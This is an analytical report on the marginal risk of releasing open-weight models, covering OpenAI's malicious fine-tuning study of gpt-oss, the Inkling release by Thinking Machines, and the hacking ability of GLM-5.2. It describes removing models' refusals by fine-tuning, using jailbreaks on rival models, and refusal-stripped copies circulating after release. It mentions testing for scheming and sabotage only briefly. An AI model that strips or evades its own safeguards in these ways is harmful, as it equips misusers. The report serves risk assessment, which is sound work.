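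The question about the High threshold concerns absolute risk, and the question about other open models concerns marginal risk. Asking both is better than asking only the second, because a fixed limit on absolute risk would eventually stop a series of releases that each add a little risk.

For the comparison, OpenAI chose three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also used o3, one of its own strong closed models, which it had rated below High. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by tricking it, or by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had done.

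### Biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests. One requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Another uses multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn in a laboratory or from colleagues and seldom write down. In ProtocolQA, the model must identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure that contains a deliberate error. TroubleshootingBench, a new test, does the same with procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are unavailable online. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests.

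| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Within noise of all three | Below | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | Within about a point | Above most individuals, below their consensus |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly above all three | Below | Below the better experts |
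| SecureBio's four tests | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About level on average | No overall figure |

The training greatly raised the score on the long-answer test, where the released model scores zero because it refuses to answer. Part of the improvement in biology therefore came from removing refusals rather than teaching the model anything. The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, on the other models, so refusals do not explain the remaining differences.

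OpenAI's documents differ slightly on how gpt-oss compares with o3. The study puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card ranks o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, so their figures are not exactly comparable, and a one-point difference means very little. SecureBio's assessment was slightly less favorable to gpt-oss than the average scores suggest. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found it less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough.

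The researchers also compared gpt-oss as released, without a browser, with the other open models. This comparison is fairer, because nobody had fine-tuned the others or given them browsers. On most of the tests, at least one of the other models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

That result depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when Alibaba and Moonshot published them partway through the work. According to the model card, these two models were good enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. The added risk of releasing gpt-oss therefore shrank during testing because competitors had released stronger open models, even though gpt-oss itself had become no safer.

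### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier ones and tested it on challenges for professionals. Its score rose slightly, a change that could be due to chance, and remained below o3's by 3 percentage points, according to the model card.

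They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored zero without hints. The study implies that some succeeded with hints, although the model card reports that none did.

Malicious fine-tuning achieved less in hacking than in biology, for reasons fairly specific to gpt-oss. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not help. The browser didn't help much either, because the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses: the model misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. An attacker would find these hard to fix with a little extra training, but the next generation of models might not have them.

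An attacker can also simply let the model try again. The researchers modelled the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts as

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α allows for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. From a curve fitted to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws in private could perhaps afford that. On a live system, so many attempts would probably attract attention.

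These results are decent evidence that gpt-oss was not dangerously good at hacking by the standards of the time, but they reveal little about marginal risk. OpenAI compared it only with o3 and published no figures for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking on these tests, so the results don't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open models already available. Even if those models had also scored zero on the cyber ranges, that would not have shown they were equally capable, because models that differ a good deal in ability can all fail a test that is too hard for them.

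### Halving the biology data

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests but had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. They removed the refusals from both models. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology, but it did about as well.

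This seems to conflict with the earlier point that filtering the training data gives durable protection. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, without losing unrelated abilities. But the comparison tells us little about filtering, because it tested halving the training data on a subject, which is much weaker than removing the dangerous parts. A student who reads half the textbooks on a subject may still learn most of it, because the books overlap. The two models could also differ in other ways, so the experiment was not a clean one.

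The researchers also inferred, more hopefully, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data, since halving that data had weakened the model so little. But they did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the methods that might produce a more dangerous model than theirs.

### Does the comparison support the conclusion?

The most obvious flaw in the biology comparison is that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which weakens its own case for release. It compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss with roughly the ordinary versions of the other models. Suppose fine-tuning raises gpt-oss's score on a test from 30 to 36, and a rival scores 32 without it. gpt-oss appears to lead by 4 points, but if the same training would have raised the rival to 37, an attacker gains nothing from gpt-oss. Leaving the rivals untuned can only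 overstate gpt-oss's lead, because an attacker who finds that fine-tuning makes a rival worse can use the original. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had underestimated the other models, and said that fine-tuning all of them would have taken too many resources.

As a partial correction, the researchers estimated what DeepSeek R1 could do with a browser by testing Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to run on R1. They did not build that system, so it is only a rough stand-in for what a determined attacker could make.

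The researchers may also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, because their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. An attacker with larger training sets and better tools might get more out of the model. That would raise the estimate of absolute risk, but it would raise the estimate of marginal risk only if the same methods worked less well on the older models.

Random noise is more of a problem for OpenAI's case. Some of the study's margins of error are several points wide. On SecureBio's virology test, which had 101 questions, a model that would get half of all such questions right will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 of 20 tests. Averaging over four tests and giving every model the same questions narrows this range, but a lead of 3 to 5 points could still be chance or a real step forward that a larger test would have confirmed. A series of leads too small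 to confirm would produce the ratchet described earlier.

On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss significantly outperformed its rivals both with and without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does not explain its lead. OpenAI's researchers treated this as one result among several and described the overall marginal risk as minimal. That is reasonable if every test measures about the same thing, but less so if one skill is the main obstacle for an attacker, since a model that helps with that skill could matter even if it adds nothing elsewhere. Diagnosing a failed experiment could plausibly be that skill. However, every model scored below 36.4%, the score that the best fifth of the human experts reached, and none of the tests involved growing anything in a laboratory.

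Test scores don't show some differences between the models. OpenAI's researchers name how easy a model is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run, and how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. In the earlier worked example, differences in awareness and ease of use equipped 220 more people without any gain in capability.

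The omission hardly matters for an attacker with a seven-figure budget, who could run any of these models. It matters more for a novice who downloads a copy that somebody else has modified. Such copies appeared quickly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed came out after the release.

The number of people a release reaches also matters, and it does not closely follow the model's capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the best earlier open models when it came out in late 2025. But according to CAISI, it had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own first month. An American company with a well-known chatbot can evidently reach many people who would not have looked for a Chinese model, although very few of those people want a biological weapon.

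The tendency of gpt-oss to make things up, however, could make it less useful to an attacker. Without a browser, it gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A novice who cannot recognise a false instruction may be worse off with such a model than with a textbook. But OpenAI published no matching figures for the other open models, so it is unclear whether this tendency makes gpt-oss more or less useful to an attacker than they were.

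The original summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said only that the results had "contributed to our decision" to release. The later conference version describes the net new harm from the release as "limited". That is probably right for biology. The lead of three to five points over DeepSeek R1 is small, and two newer open models had nearly caught up before gpt-oss came out, though the case would be weaker if those two models had come out later.

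### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, but the total in METR's table is eight. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent.

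Some of the changes were substantial. METR had asked for checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so it corrected the test and ran the models again. It also added training material closer to ProtocolQA and stated its assumptions about the attacker.

ProtocolQA deserved this attention because, according to METR, it was the only one of the four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI received a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covered real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, replying that the test provided a safety signal that no other test did. That is a fair answer, but it shows how little evidence there was for rating the best models of 2025 below High in biology. OpenAI had already begun treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent,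 as High in July.

METR's remaining complaint concerned the High rating, for which it had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process". After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not publish them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but cannot check how far either model was from the High threshold.

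The review was also limited. Reviewers could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days. They first saw an early draft and results from a fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet applied the method to gpt-oss. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the improved weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, though it removed a reference to the confidential draft.

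OpenAI declined one recommendation that bears directly on the no-added-risk claim. A reviewer had suggested combining results from open and closed models to see how well an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its tests, because most of the questions were harmless in themselves, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is a good reason not to run that test, but the study therefore left open how much gpt-oss might add when paired with a closed model.

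### A standard that moves

Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, criticized OpenAI's approach in the newsletter Transformer. They accept that it may seem sensible, but object that it rests on "a moving target" tied to the company's internal framework, with no external oversight. They are partly right about oversight, since outsiders improved the tests but had no say in the decision.

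The criticism that OpenAI used a moving target applies to the comparison with other open models, which changed while OpenAI was still testing. It applies less to the High threshold, which is meant to stay fixed whatever competitors publish. But nobody outside the company can see that threshold, so it could also change without outsiders noticing. OpenAI's researchers wrote that developers should consider absolute risk too, because successive releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large jump.

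Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. DeepSeek published V3.1 later in August 2025 and V3.2 around the beginning of October, when Tom's Hardware (2025) described it as new. Alibaba added more models to its Qwen3 family. In September, CAISI tested V3.1 and gpt-oss on the same 19 benchmarks. This shows that outsiders can supply some of the missing comparisons once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to withhold them.

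These releases suggest that withholding gpt-oss would have only briefly delayed the arrival of similar capabilities in open models. A possible exception is laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss had its clearest lead and the developers of the later models published nothing comparable. gpt-oss also became part of the baseline for later releases, including Meta's CWM.

OpenAI hoped that its method would guide other developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not adopt it that autumn, but by November 2026 it had gained some support in China. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is partly the work of the Chinese developer Z.ai, call worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. The American company Thinking Machines published its own fine-tuning study in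 2026. How much of this began with gpt-oss is unclear, but a developer can evidently influence others by publishing a model together with its tests, as well as by withholding one.

Open models have improved a great deal since then. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and has since found a narrower one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

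OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. They thought safe releases would then require new ways to prevent people from training a model for harmful tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

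## Inkling in 2026: what a weaker model with better support adds

gpt-oss was close to the best open models of its day, so a few points on a biology test could affect OpenAI's conclusion. Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had an easier comparison to make. It published the weights of Inkling, its first model, on 15 July 2026, when stronger open models such as GLM-5.2 were already available. In its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the company wrote that its model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt. Any risk from the release would therefore come mostly from something other than raw capability, such as the kinds of input Inkling accepts or how easily people can run and modify it.

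Axios pointed out in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* that Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. She may again decide model by model what to publish.

### The safety case

Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post it published after releasing Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

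The company's own tests covered three areas, and in all three the results were in line with those of other open models. For hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testers checked what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. They also tested ordinary misuse, including when a model was working with tools. The third set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio.

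Four outside organisations tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tested the models on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise risk beyond what existing open models allow. Where safeguards were the relevant question, the company says, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

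Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

That is plausible, given how far Inkling trails GLM-5.2, but outsiders cannot check much of it. Neither the post nor the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the weapons and hacking tests or names the comparison models. In *Inkling* (2026), Simon Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

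The fine-tuning study also seems less demanding than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but no further training on biology or hacking material. This omission matters more for Inkling than for most models, because the company promotes Inkling as quick to learn from fine-tuning. The study does not show whether Inkling would learn more from an attacker's specialised data than GLM-5.2 would.

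All these conclusions are relative. Thinking Machines reported no fixed limit like OpenAI's High threshold, so its test is open to the ratchet critique. The company has promised a more detailed framework that will include conditions for stopping a release.

### "Important but not sufficient"

Thinking Machines acknowledged that a weaker model can still make a harmful ability easier to use, a point many developers leave out. It therefore called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous-capability frontier "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's image and audio input, customisability or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

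The 220 newly equipped misusers in the earlier worked example illustrate this problem. The company argued that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capabilities, because models at least as strong in these fields can already be downloaded. But it gave no evidence that novices know of those models or can run them. A better test would be to give novices the same task with Inkling and with an older open model, and see whether more of them succeed with Inkling.

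The card's table of results at least shows how the two models differ in general ability and in refusals.

| Test | What it measures | Inkling | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Working on a computer's command line | 63.8% | 82.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 54.3% | 62.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Difficult academic questions | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 43.9% | 38.1% |
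| IFBench | Following instructions | 79.8% | 73.3% |
| FORTRESS, adversarial | Resisting harmful requests | 78.0% | 71.3% |
| FORTRESS, benign | Answering harmless look-alikes | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| StrongREJECT | Refusing plainly harmful requests | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Thinking Machines took some of the other models' scores from those models' developers, so small gaps mean little. The 19-point gap on Terminal Bench is too large to dismiss, and it is probably the most relevant to hacking because attackers also work on the command line. A skilled attacker would choose GLM-5.2 over Inkling.

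Inkling follows instructions better, is more resistant to adversarial prompts, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The announcement claimed that it had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open model in its FORTRESS comparison. Two weeks later, the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) compared a wider set of models. The open model MiniMax M2.7 scored 86.3% on the adversarial part but refused more harmless requests than Inkling.

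### Images and audio

Inkling accepts text, images and sound but produces only text, so it cannot fake a voice or a photograph. Its image input added little to what open models could already do. On MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, it scored 73.5%, while the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 79%. GLM-5.2 was weaker with images, but *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, from the newsletter mtslive, mentions that an engineer at the hosting company Baseten had given GLM-5.2 vision through extra training.

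Inkling added more in audio. It scored 56.6% on the Audio MC test, compared with 30.4% for Xiaomi's open MiMo V2.5, and led by about four or five points on two other audio tests. This mainly helps developers of voice assistants and tools for searching recordings. Misusers could already transcribe speech with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, and pass the text to GLM-5.2. Transcription loses the speaker's tone and any background sounds, but these seldom matter for what a misuser might want to do, such as sift through stolen phone calls or describe a failed experiment aloud while working at a bench. The only direct evidence on misuse is a multimodal test by Inkling's own developer, which found nothing unusual.

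### The licence

Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model with few conditions. This mainly helps businesses, including security companies that want to build a product on it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that developers were attaching more conditions to their models, such as bans on commercial use or requirements to credit the developer. A large model with few conditions is therefore useful to companies.

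A permissive licence makes almost no difference to a fraudster, who is already breaking more serious rules. Even law-abiding users often seem not to care about licences. Of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined, 31% were of models with no documented licence. Companies that openly sell unfiltered chatbots, such as Venice.ai, are a partial exception, because a developer could sue them for breaking a licence.

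### A smaller file

The standard version of Inkling stores each of its 975 billion parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes, which comes to 1,950 gigabytes. With working space, it needs about 2 terabytes of memory on AI chips, or 16 of Nvidia's H200s. The compressed version stores most parameters in about 4 bits and needs about 600 gigabytes, or eight H200s.

This halves the number of H200s but still leaves a machine that few individuals could afford. The reduction helps companies, universities and well-funded attackers, but does little for a teenager with a laptop. Users of open models mostly run much smaller ones. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

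Thinking Machines also did not need to compress Inkling itself, because another company did. Groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the same study. One of them, Unsloth, shrank Inkling to roughly one bit per parameter. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), this made the file 86% smaller but kept only about 74% of the accuracy on one measure.

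Inkling-Small, whose weights came out on 30 July, did more to widen access. Compressed, it needs 180 gigabytes of memory and fits on two H200s, and Hugging Face rents out a machine configured for it at $22 an hour. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 40 on its general index and Inkling 41, as The Decoder reported in *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. It is less accurate than Inkling on factual questions, answering 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

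DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size as Inkling-Small, is a better comparison than GLM-5.2 for judging misuse risk. It also scored 40 on the index, and it resisted only 32% of the adversarial FORTRESS requests, against 71.6% for Inkling-Small. Anyone who wanted an affordable model for harmful purposes could already have used DeepSeek's, often without removing its refusals. This comparison supports the claim of no added risk better than the company's general statement that stronger models exist.

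### Software support on the first day

On the day of release, people could run Inkling in several widely used programs, including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, and five hosting companies offered access to it. Thinking Machines had worked with makers of such programs beforehand. Without that preparation, users might have had to write code for Inkling's unusual design or wait for a volunteer to do it.

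Support of this kind helps everyone, including misusers. The unfiltered applications described earlier are indirect evidence of this, since their developers chose the Dolphin models partly because a popular program offered them ready to install. But Inkling's competitors also ran in common software, so the support mostly removed a disadvantage. If an attacker uses a hosted copy, the hosting company also has a chance to notice.

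Hosts can drop a model quickly. The hosting company Doubleword retired Inkling on 30 October and recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead, according to *Inkling-NVFP4*, its page for the compressed model. Nemotron had scored below Inkling on most tests in Thinking Machines' own table. One host's decision is weak evidence of demand. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever hosts decide.

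### Fine-tuning as a service

Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted service, lets customers fine-tune a model without owning the hardware. The company demonstrated it by asking Inkling to retrain itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the examples and the training job, ran the job in about 27 minutes, and switched to the new version.

A misuser could try to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on Tinker. This is riskier for the misuser than fine-tuning in private, because the company can monitor how people use Tinker and cut off access, but private fine-tuning of a model this large takes a good deal of hardware and skill. The extra help to misusers seems modest, and Tinker was already available. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service opened to everyone in December 2025 and could fine-tune Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open model.

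Thinking Machines argues that defenders have more to gain. It notes that the winners of a US government contest in automated software repair had fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws, and that OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to filter unsafe content. Researchers also learned how shallow trained refusals are by studying open weights directly. These examples show what open models make possible, but all of them used models other than Inkling, so they don't show that defenders lacked anything before it came out.

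Hosted fine-tuning matters more to the case for withholding. Thinking Machines argues that it provides most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor users and revoke access. If so, withholding weights deprives the public of much less when the developer offers hosted fine-tuning than when it offers only a chatbot. Hosted fine-tuning would still not meet the needs of a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere or a researcher who needs to examine the weights.

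The company presents hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage between running a monitored service and publishing the weights, but it did not use it that way for Inkling, because it released the weights and access through Tinker on the same day. It released Inkling-Small's weights about two weeks after previewing the model, once it had finished testing.

### Whether a safer model draws users away from a riskier one

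A release could reduce harm if people left a less safe model for it. Inkling is a reasonable candidate because it refuses more harmful requests than several popular open models. The effect depends on which models its users switch from. Suppose the FORTRESS scores are roughly the share of harmful requests a model resists, and a group of users makes 1,000 such requests. Inkling would comply with about 220 of them.

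| Users' previous model | Harmful requests it would comply with | Change after moving to Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 640 | 420 fewer |
| Kimi K2.5 | 459 | 239 fewer |
| GLM-5.2 | 287 | 67 fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model | 176 | 44 more |

The table shows that the same release could make some users safer and others less safe, although real users make different requests from those in the test, and hosted services often add their own filters.

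The gain applies mainly to accidents and casual misuse. Someone determined to misuse Inkling can remove its refusals or stay with a model that has fewer, as people who wanted nudity stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The refusals might not last even for ordinary customers, since Inkling is meant to be modified. A company that fine-tunes it to answer insurance questions may weaken them by accident. Thinking Machines says it is still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety.

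There is no published evidence on which models Inkling's users used before it. Companies tend to choose a model for its cost, quality and licence, so a safer model probably has to beat the alternatives on those before its safety can help anyone.

### One open model training another

After Inkling's main training run, Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on text generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from its competitor Moonshot. Developers usually do this to give a new model a basic ability to answer questions and use tools, so that reinforcement learning has some successes to reward. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing used after the main run, and most of the rest went into more than 30 million practice attempts at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

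Kimi K2.5 also had an open predecessor. Moonshot made it by training Kimi K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments, of text and visual data, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot then published the weights so that others could refine the model. Hugging Face suggests using Inkling to train smaller models that run on a phone or laptop. A release can therefore contribute to harm done with other models that it helped produce.

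Publishing a model may also bring later models into S, the set of public models, sooner or make them better. The earlier formula for added risk leaves out this effect if an analyst treats S as fixed apart from the added model. An open model that matches its rivals on every test of dangerous capabilities might still produce unusually good training data for other models, for example because it writes clear examples of using software tools.

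It is unclear how much withholding weights would prevent. Thinking Machines used several open models, and could presumably have used more text from the others if Kimi K2.5 had been unavailable. Developers can also still learn from published research when weights are withheld. The part of Inkling's design that divides work among specialised sub-networks largely follows DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had described in a paper. Developers can train on the outputs of closed models too, although providers usually forbid customers to use those outputs to train competing models.

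A student model does not necessarily inherit its teacher's weaknesses. Inkling's teacher, Kimi K2.5, scored 54.1% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, well below Inkling's 78%, so Thinking Machines evidently improved on Kimi's refusals in later training.

### Which models people adopt

Support and reputation can matter as much as test scores in deciding which models people use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face as part of a project that promotes investment in open models. Because small models get far more downloads than large ones, they compared each model with others of its size:

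relative adoption = downloads of the model t days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

A score of 1 means that a model is level with the tenth most popular model in its class.

| Model | After 7 days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 17.0 | 11.0 after 60 days |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 5.9 | 7.4 after 90 days |
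| MiniMax M2.1 (MiniMax) | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |

The scores differ widely and can rise or fall over time. MiniMax M2.1 started well and faded, while Kimi K2.5 started slowly and became popular, so an evaluator who looked only at the first week would have misjudged both. The success of gpt-oss is hard to explain by capability alone, since Chinese companies had the strongest open models when it came out. Its well-known American developer and modest hardware requirements probably helped.

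People who build on open models change their preferences fairly quickly. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen had 69% by February 2026. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day during the first seven months of 2026. The steady pace suggests people were not simply reacting to new launches.

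Builders who moved from Mistral to Llama to Qwen could presumably move again if one developer stopped publishing, which supports the claim that releasing a comparable model adds no risk. But they moved because the newer models offered something the older ones didn't, so those releases did add to what people could build.

Qwen's success came largely from publishing many small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated software, which especially inflates the figures for small models. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download of a model per user per day. They also found Chinese developers ahead of American ones in the year to August 2025, but by a much narrower margin of 17.1% to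 15.8%.

People keep using older models for a long time. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 the same year. AI World reports that in 2025, small Qwen2.5 models were downloaded more than 750 million times and the two Llama versions more than 500 million times. A new model therefore competes with familiar models as well as the latest ones. According to *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, adoption of models from newer entrants such as Z.ai and Moonshot was quite limited at the start of 2026, despite their strong test results.

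Inkling is a newer entrant with weaker results, and it is too large for most people to run. Unless it attracted an unusual following, its main effect on misuse would have come through Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines also appears to see more promise in the smaller size, since Interconnects lists a November announcement of Inkling-Small's successor, Inkling 2 Small.

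## GLM-5.3 in 2026: a large gain from a base that was already public

Inkling trailed models that anyone could already download. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, was well ahead of them at building exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to attack it. Xu reports in *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* that Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2, which it had published in June, and improved it with much further training instead of doing a new main training run. GLM-5.2 as published did not match GLM-5.3, so whether it counts as comparable depends on whether one also considers what other people could have made from it.

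### GLM-5.2 and the gap between open and closed models

AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on two tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest called for ten or more years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. On the second test, the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

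AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. Those networks were also undefended, and a model that stops partway through may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that helps only if some attempts succeed. V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models even then. The saving with GLM-5.2 is smaller but more useful. For an attacker with a fixed budget,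 GLM-5.2 probably trails the closed models by less than the release dates suggest.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, released in February. The assessment's scores show how much the choice of test affects whether two models look alike.

| CAISI's test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
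| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive | Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

All three models score above 90% on the first two tests, which leaves little room for differences to show. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability, scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. An evaluator who relied on the first two tests would have called the two models comparable. The PortBench scores would have given that evaluator some reason to suspect a gap, since programming and hacking ability tend to rise together, but only a test of hacking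 itself shows how large the gap is.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

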